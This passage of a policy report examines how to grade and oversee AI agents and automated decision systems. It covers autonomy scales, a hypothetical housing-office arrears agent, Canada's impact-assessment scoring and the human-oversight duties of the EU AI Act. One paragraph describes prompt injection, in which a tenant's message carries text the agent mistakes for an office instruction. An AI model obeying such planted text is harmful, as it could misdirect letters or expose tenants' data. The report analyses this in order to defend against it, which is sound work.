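|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own tasks alongside the user | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
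| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it meets an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential action | Approves or rejects, and supplies missing items such as passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and acts alone, and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the log and can switch everything off |

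They regard the level of autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. They illustrate this by describing how one agent with fixed tools would handle the same request at each level. The request is for help in understanding generative AI's effect on the US economy. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. By the same reasoning, a housing office can ask its supplier for less autonomy without accepting a weaker model.

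The role names are easy to misread because some scales apply them to the person and others to the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, also covers a scale by Morris and colleagues on which a "consultant" is an AI that does substantial work only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is a person whom a largely independent agent calls on. An assessment that records "consultant level" without naming the scale could mean either.

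### One agent on both scales

Suppose the housing office sets up its agent to collect rent records and tenants' messages and calculate what each tenant owes. The agent sends payment reminders on its own and tells an officer afterwards. It also drafts formal notices, which can lead to eviction, but sends one only if an officer approves it.

On the older scale, the agent is highly automated in collecting and analysing information. In choosing an action, it is at level 7 for reminders and level 5 for formal notices. Implementation is highly automated for both because the agent sends them itself. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the agent has a single grade, level 4, because it works alone except when it needs consent for a consequential action.

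That grade alone does not show that most of the letters go out without anyone's approval. The four-function description shows this, but it treats each decision separately. A reminder the agent sends after three steps is at level 7, and so is one it sends after 200 steps, some of them wrong. Neither scale records which accounts the agent can use, whether the office can undo its actions, or how the agent has changed since last year.

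A more serious limitation for rights-impact assessments is that the scale for agents leaves out the tenant. The user is whoever makes the request, here the housing officer. The agent is at level 4 whether a tenant can get a wrong letter withdrawn with one phone call or has to go to court. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent. If a supervising agent approved the formal notices, the arrears agent could keep its grade even though no person had read any of them. An assessor should therefore count only human inputs.

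*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that a high degree of automation can coexist with a high degree of human control. For example, the housing agent could write and send every reminder while officers could still withdraw any of them until the next morning and change the agent's rules at any time.

Feng and colleagues propose a test for assigning levels. The tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without help and assigns it level 5 if it succeeds often enough. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer involvement, until the agent reaches the required success rate. This could mislead an assessor, because an agent that sends faulty letters without asking would fail the first round and get a lower level, even though it would keep sending them without asking at the housing office. The assessor should record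 what the agent does without help, even if it does it badly.

### What official guidance asks

Article 3(1) of the AI Act includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system, which is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The preamble describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as an ability to learn during use. The definition helps determine whether the Act applies, but it does not grade systems by how autonomous they are. A model that ranks claims once a night can meet it as easily as an agent that writes to tenants. A system that never changes can also meet it, because the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional.

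In question C.5.1 of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe asks whether the system has a high level of automation or operational "autonomy", and what risks could arise when it deals with affected people without full human control. The question covers the tenant, whom the scale for agents leaves out. The Council lists risks including harm to people's dignity and weaker accountability. It also warns of an "illusory" sense of oversight, where a person nominally supervises a task that the system largely carries out. But it does not define "high", so two assessors could easily disagree about whether the arrears agent qualifies. Counting the agent's steps and listing its permissions first would give them more evidence to judge by.

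The Council of Europe's HUDERIA illustrates short-term effects with a similar example, a chatbot that a municipal housing office uses to answer tenants' questions about arrears, eviction notices and complaints. If the office let the chatbot send eviction notices, the effects on a family could last for years.

IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. It describes how Dayos, a business automation company, applied similar criteria to its own IT support. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its AI agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which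 include security changes.

Dayos puts access requests in the most automated group because it considers them fully reversible. That is doubtful for personal data, because an administrator can withdraw access to a tenant's file, but the person who had it will still know what they read.

Data protection authorities have concentrated on how agents handle personal data. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by the Spanish authority AEPD, is an introduction for organisations that plan to use agents. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, its recommended measures include controls on how autonomously an agent acts, catalogues and whitelists of services, and strict limits on how long an agent keeps its memories. At the housing office, such a limit would make the note "tenant unreliable" expire. Iglesias explains in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial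 Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the authority also expects organisations to document where data go and to analyse who is responsible when an agent uses outside services.

*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by the French data protection authority (CNIL) and the country's council for AI and digital technology (CIANum), expresses more concern. It warns that agents' growing autonomy raises questions about how to apply data protection law and weakens users' control over where their personal data go. The concern about control fits someone who lets an agent manage her own email. At the housing office, the officer instructs the agent, but the data are about tenants, who have even less control because they may not know the agent exists.

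### What the arrears agent may do

The supplier calls its product an "arrears assistant" that can read files, send letters and book payments. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* points out that a role label in a team of research agents describes an expected function but may leave open who has the right to decide. The verbs "read", "send" and "book" are not much clearer. Each covers actions with very different consequences, so the assessor splits them into more specific actions.

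| Permission | Rights it touches | Possible harm | Limit or approval point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read rent accounts and contact details | Data protection, private life | The agent looks through the records of tenants who owe nothing | Read-only access to accounts in arrears; a log of every file it opens |
| Read notes on health and family | Private life, non-discrimination | An illness affects how the agent treats the tenant, or appears in a letter | No access by default; an officer can release a single document |
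| Send payment reminders | Private life | A letter with private details goes to an old address | Fixed template; address on file only; at most one every two weeks |
| Send formal notices | Respect for the home, effective remedy | A legal deadline starts because of a debt that does not exist | The agent drafts; an officer approves each notice |
| Record incoming payments | Property, respect for the home | The agent credits one tenant's rent to another | Automatic only if name, reference and sum match |
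| Collect instalments by direct debit | Property, social and housing assistance | A family has no money left for food | Only under a plan the tenant has agreed to; an officer approves the first payment and any increase |

The agent has no permission to start other agents, so the table does not need a row for that. If the supplier added this feature later, every limit in the table would have to apply to the new agents as well.

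IMDA recommends limiting an agent through technical barriers rather than written instructions wherever possible. The office could write "never open medical notes" in the agent's instructions, but the agent may fail to follow them. If its account has no access to the notes, it cannot open them, whatever instructions it receives. IMDA also advises that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Otherwise, a trainee who is not allowed to see medical notes could ask the agent to summarise them.

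An assessor can see some dangers only by considering several permissions together. The agent reads tenants' messages, and anyone can send one. A violent former partner could pose as the tenant and ask for a copy of her letters to be sent to a "new address". A message might also contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from the office, an attack known as prompt injection. The rule that letters go only to the address on file protects the tenant from both, provided the agent can't change that address.

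A mistake in a reversible action can also cause a mistake in an irreversible one. Suppose the agent credits a tenant's rent to her neighbour's account, sends her a reminder the next day and drafts a formal notice three weeks later. The officer compares the notice with the rent account and finds that they match, because the mistake is in the account. The officer's approval can protect the tenant only if the officer also sees the bank record.

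The office then has to check that it can staff the approval points. If the agent prepares 1,500 reminders and 60 formal notices a month and a proper check takes five minutes, approving the notices takes five hours a month. Approving every letter would take 130 hours, most of one employee's working time, and the employee would probably start to skim. Holding the reminders until the next morning takes much less staff time and lets staff withdraw a bad batch. Finding out whether officers read what they approve requires separate evidence about their behavior.

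### When the agent changes

The assessment took weeks and describes the agent as it was at the time, but later changes may each take only minutes. A month later, an officer asks the agent to pursue former tenants too. The supplier installs a new model, and another department connects the agent to its own records.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party test an agent and issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The certificate would apply only to one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew it if any of these changed, with a faster procedure for minor updates. A developer that updates its model every month would need twelve renewals a year, so it might delay useful security fixes, or the certifier might come to treat renewals as routine.

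An office can avoid some of this work by assessing the agent's limits instead of its tasks. The assessor considers the worst the agent could do to a tenant with its present permissions, whatever it is asked to do. New tasks that stay within those permissions and concern the same people then need only a short check, while a change to the permissions needs a full assessment. The AI Act takes a comparable approach to high-risk systems that keep learning. If the provider planned a change and documented it in the original conformity assessment, the change does not count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment.

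This works for an agent with six narrow permissions, but it works badly for one that operates a whole computer. In the worst case, that agent could do almost anything an officer can do, and an assessment that rates everything as possible doesn't help set priorities. That is a good reason for a housing office not to buy such an agent for this job.

The Council of Europe advises organisations to update or repeat the assessment when they put a system to a new purpose, but otherwise leaves the triggers to them. For the housing office, a workable set might look like this:

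| Change | Example | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| New purpose or new group of people | The agent also pursues former tenants | Repeat the assessment |
| New action, or power to start other agents | The agent can cancel a payment plan | Assess it with the existing permissions before switching it on |
| Weaker limit or fewer approvals | Formal notices go out unless an officer objects within a day | Repeat the ratings for everyone the limit protected |
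| New model or rewritten instructions | The supplier installs its latest version | Rerun a fixed set of cases; reassess if results worsen for any group |
| New source of information | The agent reads records from the benefits office | Check privacy, accuracy and the risk of hostile text |
| Unexpected results | Complaints double, or officers reject far more drafts | Find the cause and review the ratings |
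| No effect on what the agent does | The letterhead has a new logo | Note it in the log |

The change in the third row matters even though it looks small. It moves formal notices from level 5 to level 6 on the older scale, so a notice can reach a tenant without anyone having read it.

Testing a new model on a fixed set of cases with known correct answers is useful, but it can miss errors. Suppose the office tries the new version on 200 old arrears cases and finds no wrong letters. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At 1,500 reminders a month, that would be more than 20 wrong letters a month. The office should therefore keep checking samples of real letters after the update, with enough tenants from smaller groups to notice if the errors fall mainly on them.

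### Whether existing duties are enough

Agents arguably need no reassessment rules of their own. Article 35 of the GDPR already requires organisations to review a DPIA at least when the risk of the processing changes, and Article 27 of the AI Act will require deployers to update a FRIA when they consider that one of its elements is out of date. Both duties cover an agent that gains the power to send eviction notices, although neither article mentions agents.

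The Spanish authority's approach supports this view. According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), the authority treats agents as a way of processing personal data, not as an isolated technology. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* describes how the guidance applies existing GDPR obligations to the way agents work. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) concludes that adding an agent to a process will often be a real change in the processing, so the organisation has to reassess its compliance. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* adds that, in the authority's view, agents can even strengthen compliance if their designers build in data protection from the start. A hypothetical arrears agent might open only the two documents it needs, while a hurried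 officer would scroll through the whole file.

The argument is convincing on the wording of the duties. A separate law on agents would also have to define agents, and suppliers would have a reason to design products that fall just outside the definition.

It is weaker on how an organisation finds out that a duty applies, because someone first has to notice the change. An agent can take on a new task because an officer typed one sentence, and the person responsible for the assessment may never hear of it. IMDA holds that existing principles such as transparency and accountability continue to apply to agents, but even it says that organisations need to translate them into practice.

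Much of that translation is routine administrative work. The housing office can require a second person to approve any new permission and have the system notify the assessor automatically. It can also require the supplier by contract to give two weeks' notice before installing a new model. If the supplier refuses, the office will learn of a new model only from its effects on tenants, and should account for that when it rates the probability of harm.

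## How Canada's scoring turns risk into required human involvement

Canada's federal government has a fixed rule for how much a person must be involved in a system's decisions. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers add up to a score that places the system in one of four levels. The level determines, among other things, whether a person must make the final decision. Article 27 doesn't set how much work a person has to do, since deployers only have to describe their oversight, and an assessor can list an agent's permissions and count its steps without learning this.

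Canada scores risk with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and the Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets how much human involvement the score requires. According to the Government of Canada, the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and to systems developed, bought or significantly modified after 1 April 2020. The Canada Revenue Agency's own statute exempts the agency from the directive, so the directive does not cover an automated decision about someone's tax.

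The department fills in the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the second version. It must also review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the web page for an earlier version of the questionnaire, gives an estimated completion time of at least 35 minutes.

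### From answers to a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026) describes a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. Each answer has a fixed weight. In an example from the Government of Canada's public description of the software, "Yes" adds three points and "No" adds none. The code is open, so outsiders can look up the weights and dispute them.

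The risk points fall into six areas. The last column shows how many points each area had in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had 51 risk questions.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total | Earlier maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% | 27 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% | 0 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% | 6 |
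| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% | 7 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% | 42 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% | 44 |
| Total (raw impact score) | 65 | 169 | 100% | 126 |

On the mitigation side, four questions about consultation carry 10 points, and 37 questions about data quality, procedural fairness and privacy carry 67. A department that earns at least 80% of these 77 points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its raw risk score. Otherwise, the score stays the same. Either way, the result is called the current score.

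The level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. The official bands use whole percentages and leave small gaps, such as between 50% and 51%, so the point ranges below assume rounding to the nearest percent.

| Level | Impact | Percentage | Points out of 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | 0–43 |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 |
| III | High | 51–75% | 86–127 |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | 128–169 |

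### What each level requires

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets these requirements:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | None needed in individual decisions | None needed in individual decisions | Specific points where people intervene; a person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
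| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | The same notice, plus published documentation about the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation of any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Training | None | Documentation on the system's design and functions | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff took them |
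| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the civil servant who runs the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Levels III and IV also require a plan for continuing the service if the system becomes unavailable. According to the immigration department's published assessment, IRCC (2023), the individual explanation must cover the system's role in the decision, the data and where they came from, the criteria, the output, and the main factors behind the decision.

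Required human involvement increases most between Levels II and III. The benefits office in the earlier examples could use its software to refuse claims automatically at Level II, if it were a federal body and other law allowed it. At Level III, an official would have to make every refusal.

The government has since amended the directive, most recently on 24 June 2025, to increase transparency, strengthen the accountability of senior officials, and improve testing and monitoring (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The consultation draft for these amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between Levels II and III but defined the human role more specifically for both groups. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system's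 decisions. At Levels III and IV, they would also review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

The draft also gave Level I some duties that it lacked in 2023. Clients would receive a notice, staff would receive basic training, and the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program would approve the system. At every level, departments would document complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to find problems.

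A department should work from the adopted directive, since details of the draft could have changed before June 2025. Later official pages confirm the general structure. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still says the extent of human involvement rises with the level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which uses the directive's new numbering, still sets a minimum of one expert at Levels II and III and two at Level IV, where the experts must produce at least two independent reports.

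### A score of 90

Suppose the benefits office is a federal body and its software scores 90 of the 169 risk points. That is 53.3%, which puts it at Level III, so an official has to make the final decision on each claim.

Suppose the office also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%. It then deducts 15% from its 90 points, leaving 76.5 points, or 45.3%. If the current score sets the level, the system drops to Level II, and the 2023 text no longer requires an official to make the decision.

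With 61 mitigation points, the office would get no deduction and would stay at Level III. One answer, such as whether it logs changes to the model, could therefore determine whether thousands of claimants have a human decision-maker. The deduction would move any project with a raw score of 86 to 100 from Level III to Level II. It would also move projects with raw scores of 128 to 150 from Level IV to Level III, where they need one expert reviewer instead of two and don't need approval from ministers.

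An office can reach the threshold without consulting anyone, because full marks on the other 37 mitigation questions total 67 points, five more than it needs. Consultation still counts for more than before, when it was worth 2 of 46 mitigation points.

At the design stage, the office can also earn points for measures it has only promised. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) words most mitigation questions in two ways. During design, the office answers whether the project *will* have a recourse process or an audit trail, and during implementation, it answers whether the project *has* one. The second assessment should reveal broken promises, but by then the office may have built software and planned staffing for a process in which no official decides.

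Some of the mitigation questions are about human oversight itself, such as whether the department logs each override of the system and trains staff about automation bias. Rewarding these practices is sensible, but the points could help the office drop to Level II and stop having officials decide, which would make the training and the override log much less useful.

### Which score sets the level

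All this assumes that the reduced score determines the level, but the official page is unclear on this point. After explaining the deduction, it bases the level on the project's "score percentage", which could mean the raw or the current score. It then adds that implementing the measures required at each level "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project".

The impact level is more likely based on the reduced score, because the deduction would otherwise have no effect on anything the directive requires. The Government of Canada also says the software's assessment combines the raw impact score and the mitigation score. The sentence about implementing measures fits this reading if it refers to what happens after scoring. A Level III department that hires a peer reviewer and trains its staff, as Level III requires, does not move to Level II by doing so. It has to complete a new AIA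 with updated information, in which the measures could earn points.

Published results can show whether the raw or current score determines the impact level only if a deduction moves a project from one level to another. The two scores are identical in two published assessments of employment insurance systems, so those assessments fit either reading. The Secretariat could clarify the rule by adding the word "current" to one sentence.

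If raw risk set the level, a department would need human decision-makers for every high-risk system, however well it managed the data. Using the reduced score means good management can remove that requirement. This may be reasonable for measures that make wrong decisions rarer, such as testing the data for bias. It is harder to justify for a privacy assessment, which doesn't help a family whose claim the software wrongly refuses.

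### What the weights reward

The decision area has one scored question, about the subject of the decision. Its categories include health, social assistance, immigration, employment and law enforcement. The question does not cover how much of the decision the department has delegated.

Questions about delegation appear under impact. In the 2025 text, the department states whether it plans full automation, where the system makes the decision, or partial automation, where the system supports an officer (question 8.1). It also states whether the system will make decisions or assessments that require judgement or discretion (8.3), and whether the system will do something that no person currently does (8.7). In a further question, the department describes the system's role in its own words.

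These are the right subjects, but the answer options are too broad to separate different arrangements. "Partial automation" covers assessments, recommendations and intermediate decisions, so it would include three of the benefits office's four arrangements: sorting files, holding payments until an investigator has finished, and recommending refusals. The free-text answer could show the difference, but someone would have to read it, because a description earns no points. The 2025 text does not list the weights, but 20 questions share the 52 impact points, so choosing full instead of partial automation can probably change the total by only a few points.

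The questionnaire gives autonomy even less attention. It covers whether an algorithm keeps learning, whether the system connects to other IT systems, and whether the department controls access to it. It has no question about how many steps the system takes between human inputs or which actions it can perform without approval. A department could give the same answers for an agent that drafts one letter and an agent that runs a case for a month.

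Because the areas are added together, a system with very severe effects can still be placed at Level II, where a person does not have to make the final decision. For example, a system would get the maximum for impact and for the decision, 60 points in total, if its effects on rights, health and income were very high, irreversible and permanent. If it scored nothing elsewhere, it would be at 35.5%, which is Level II. The directive's description of Level IV refers to irreversible and perpetual effects, but the level depends on the score.

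No real system is likely to score zero in the other areas, because decisions about people nearly always involve personal data. But to reach Level III, this system would need another 26 points for factors such as unstructured data, outside suppliers or an algorithm that is hard to explain. A simple program that uses well-organised departmental records could score too low for Level III and still do grave harm. The four areas other than impact and decision are together worth 109 points, so in theory a project could reach Level III without affecting anyone.

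There is a case for giving data the most points of any area, because the data questions cover bias and inaccuracy in records, which cause wrong decisions. But the questions also cover the data's security classification, which affects how closely a department must guard its files more than whether a person should decide a claim.

The Catalan model avoids this problem by rating each right separately and never adding the results. Canada could keep its points but require at least Level III for any system whose effect on people's rights is rated "very high" by the department, whatever it scores elsewhere. Departments might choose "high" instead, but they would have to defend that answer in a published document.

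### When a department does not know

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious on the mitigation questions, where a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but not on the risk questions, where an unknown risk is scored as low.

Suppose the benefits office bought its software from a supplier that discloses little, so the office cannot answer questions that would have added six of its 90 points. It then scores 84, or 49.7%, which puts it at Level II even though it has adopted no safeguards. The office is no longer required to have a human make the decision, although the supplier's secrecy is a good reason to have one.

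The 2025 text limits the problem on some questions. A department can answer "Unsure" when asked whether its training data are representative or contain biases, but must then explain why. If "Unsure" scores as high as the riskier answer, departments have a reason to find out the answer. Extending that rule to every risk question would be a simple improvement.

Peer reviewers can correct a wrong answer in the assessment. The Government of Canada tells them to start by checking the department's answers against the evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find a discrepancy, it tells them to pause the review until the department has dealt with it. Reviewers need relevant experience, normally at least five years, and must disclose conflicts of interest, including payment for the review. The department publishes their report or a summary before launch. Reviewers cannot block the system,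 but the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program considers their report before deciding.

Level I systems also need no peer review, even though a low score is most likely to be wrong there. A department that underrates its system enough to place it in Level I therefore avoids the experts who would have noticed the error.

### Sorting employment insurance files

A published assessment shows how the required oversight can differ from what a department does. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model that helps manage the workload of recalculating claims for employment insurance, the benefit for people who have lost their jobs. The system has a raw score of 30, a current score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which puts it at Level I.

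At that level, the directive required no human involvement in individual decisions, no peer review and no notice to claimants. On paper, the department has more human oversight than the score requires. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file, and a separate branch reviews contentious issues for accuracy and fairness.

Yet the model can affect claimants in ways that the officers' work does not address. If it gives low priority to a claim on which the government underpaid someone, that person may wait a long time for the money even though no one has refused it. An officer would get involved if the person inquired, but claimants who receive no notice have little reason to inquire. For this system, the notice that the 2024 draft proposed for Level I could help claimants more than a rule about who makes the final decision.

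The score was also close to the boundary for Level II, which requires a notice and a peer review. If the assessment used the earlier 126-point scale, the system's 30 points come to 23.8%, and three more would have put it at Level II.

A related model looks for recalculations likely to change a claimant's benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model show a lower score, 27, but a higher level, Level II. On the 126-point scale, 27 points would be Level I. A score of 27 reaches Level II only if the maximum was below 108, so the two assessments probably used different versions of the questionnaire. A reader who compares the points without checking the version would rank the two systems in the wrong order.

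### What reviewers criticised and what changed

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, written by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Secretariat's own staff, is one of the more detailed critiques. It examines the directive as it stood before 2023 and proposes amendments, many of which the government adopted in April 2023.

| Problem before 2023 | Rule in the 2023 text |
|---|---|
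| The directive did not protect federal employees | It covers decisions about people inside and outside government |
| Departments had to test data for bias, but not models | They must test both |
| Nobody had defined a "meaningful explanation" | The directive lists what an explanation must contain |
| Peer reviews could remain unpublished | Departments publish the review or a summary before launch |
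| The deadline for releasing an AIA was unclear | Departments release it before launch |
| Staff had to review the directive every six months | They review it every two years |

As a result of the first change, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers a prototype AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases, the kind of internal service that the old scope left out. The department rated the assistant Level II while it was still in design. The published form shows the points for individual answers, so an employee who disagrees with the rating can see where it came from.

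Bitar and colleagues also warned that automation bias could interfere with the oversight that Levels III and IV require, because people tend to see a system's output as objective. The 2023 amendments still required a human to make the final decision but set no standard for how that person should examine the case. The 2024 draft went further by including a review for accuracy and appropriateness. Judging whether such requirements improve decisions takes evidence on how people oversee these systems.

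Departments and officials who break the directive can face consequences ranging from extra training to financial penalties, but Bitar and colleagues reported that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under it.

*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a study for the privacy research group World Privacy Forum, criticised reliance on numerical scores from self-assessments. People can misread such scores, especially where guidance is poor, and a number can make a complex legal idea such as fairness look simpler than it is. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials who oversee the AIA, acknowledged to Kaye that the assessments vary in quality. He thought they had improved over five years, partly because early ones often came from IT departments whose staff knew little about law or social effects. Departments do not have to work with his team on the assessments.

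Kaye also found that publishing the assessments helps people outside government. For Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, the immigration department's assessments are the main public source on the systems that affect his clients. One assessment came with an analysis of effects by gender, age and other characteristics. He and other lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how a triage tool sorts applicants. Those facts are more useful in a client's case than the score alone.

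The fourth review led to the 2025 amendments and a longer questionnaire, with more space to explain a system's effects and safeguards. The score now covers more of the system and algorithm, and their combined points rose from 6 to 32. The deduction and the percentage bands stayed the same.

AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from a Canadian AI safety group, went further, calling for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It cited nuclear power and aviation as models. Safety cases would deal with the problem of unknown answers, because a department could not launch a system without showing how it behaves. They would also cost far more than a questionnaire, which is hard to justify for a tool that sorts simple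 applications. One compromise would be to require them only at Level IV, where ministers already have to approve the system and would have better evidence to judge it by.

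## What human oversight has to consist of

At Canada's two highest impact levels, an official must make the final decision, but an official who confirms 120 recommendations a day without opening the files is still making the final decision. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, calls oversight "meaningful" only if a person's active involvement improves the decisions. Whether their involvement does so depends on when they step in, what they can see and change, and how much time they have.

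### When a person can step in

| Form of oversight | At the benefits office | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each decision | A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommended refusal | A wrong refusal, if the file shows the error | Harm while the claim waits; errors the caseworker can't see |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | A supervisor watches the refusal rate and can stop the software | Further harm from a sudden fault | Harm before anyone notices; isolated errors |
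| Review after the event | Staff recheck a sample of decisions; claimants appeal | Lasting loss, if the office pays arrears; repeats of the same error | The initial loss; errors in cases nobody reviews |
| Control over use | A senior manager can refuse to launch the software or withdraw it | Harm from a system that is unlawful or unfair in general | Occasional errors by a system worth keeping |

Approval can come too late even when it comes before the formal decision. The EDPS points out that a system for selecting people to arrest or search can harm them before an officer checks the result and lets them go. The benefits office has the same problem if a flag stops payment until a caseworker reviews the file. Reviewers can also approve or reject only what the system shows them. If the software overlooks claimants who are owed more money, no caseworker can correct the mistake.

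Monitoring suits systems that make too many decisions for a person to approve each one. A supervisor can notice that refusals have tripled since yesterday's update, but one wrong refusal among thousands looks like any other. The supervisor can't rely on the system to flag doubtful cases either. According to the EDPS, a system may detect that it is uncertain and still carry on, particularly if its developers built no mechanism for handing a case over. People also struggle to stay alert for a rare failure. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

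Reviewing decisions after they are made also leaves gaps. If the office rechecks a random 10% of refusals, a wrongly refused family that doesn't appeal has a 90% chance of never having its case reviewed. The EDPS recommends checking a larger share where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and choosing samples that can reveal differences between groups.

Only overseers who control a system's use can stop one that should not be running at all. Tribunals corrected individual Robodebt debts for years but could not stop the scheme. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

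### What the provider has to make possible

The European Commission's view is that adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). That view comes from draft guidelines that are not binding. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on deployers' duties will follow. In the meantime, the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes through the oversight requirements paragraph by paragraph.

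Those requirements are in Article 14. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the FRIA's description of the process can leave out. The provider must enable the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

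- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular case not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

A caseworker who sees only "risk: 83" can do little of this. She can't tell whether 83% of such claims turn out to be ineligible or whether this claim only scores higher than 83% of the others, in which case it may well be eligible. To override the score, she needs a button that releases the payment, not just a box for comments.

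The assessor should also ask what a "safe state" is for this office. If stopping the software freezes every pending claim, a supervisor who stops it to protect claimants will leave thousands of them without money. In a safe state here, payments continue and staff process claims by the old procedure.

Awareness of automation bias is the hardest of the five to secure by design. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it takes experiments to find out whether the warning changes what caseworkers do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the override button exists, but has to give caseworkers files with known errors to find out whether they press it when they should.

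Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The provider builds them into the system, where technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to apply. For the benefits software, the provider might build a screen that shows the reasons for each flag, and tell the office to train its caseworkers and limit their caseload.

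The provider identifies both types of measure but may not know how many claims the office will flag. If the instructions only call for "review by a competent person", the office can follow them and still give that person three minutes for the review. The FRIA has the same weakness because its account of oversight follows the same instructions.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this is because an incorrect match can have serious consequences. The preamble also allows the two people to come from different organisations, and one of them to be the person operating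 the system.

How much the second person adds depends on whether the two people check the match "separately". Suppose each of two officers would miss 10 of every 100 false matches. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same false match only once in 100. If the second officer sees the first one's answer and copies it half the time, between five and six of every 100 will get through. The one-in-100 figure is optimistic even for separate checks, because a blurred image can mislead both officers. The EDPS distinguishes a second check that follows the first from two parallel checks in which neither person knows the other's decision, and notes that parallel checks reduce the influence of the first judgement. An assessment should state which method the deployer uses.

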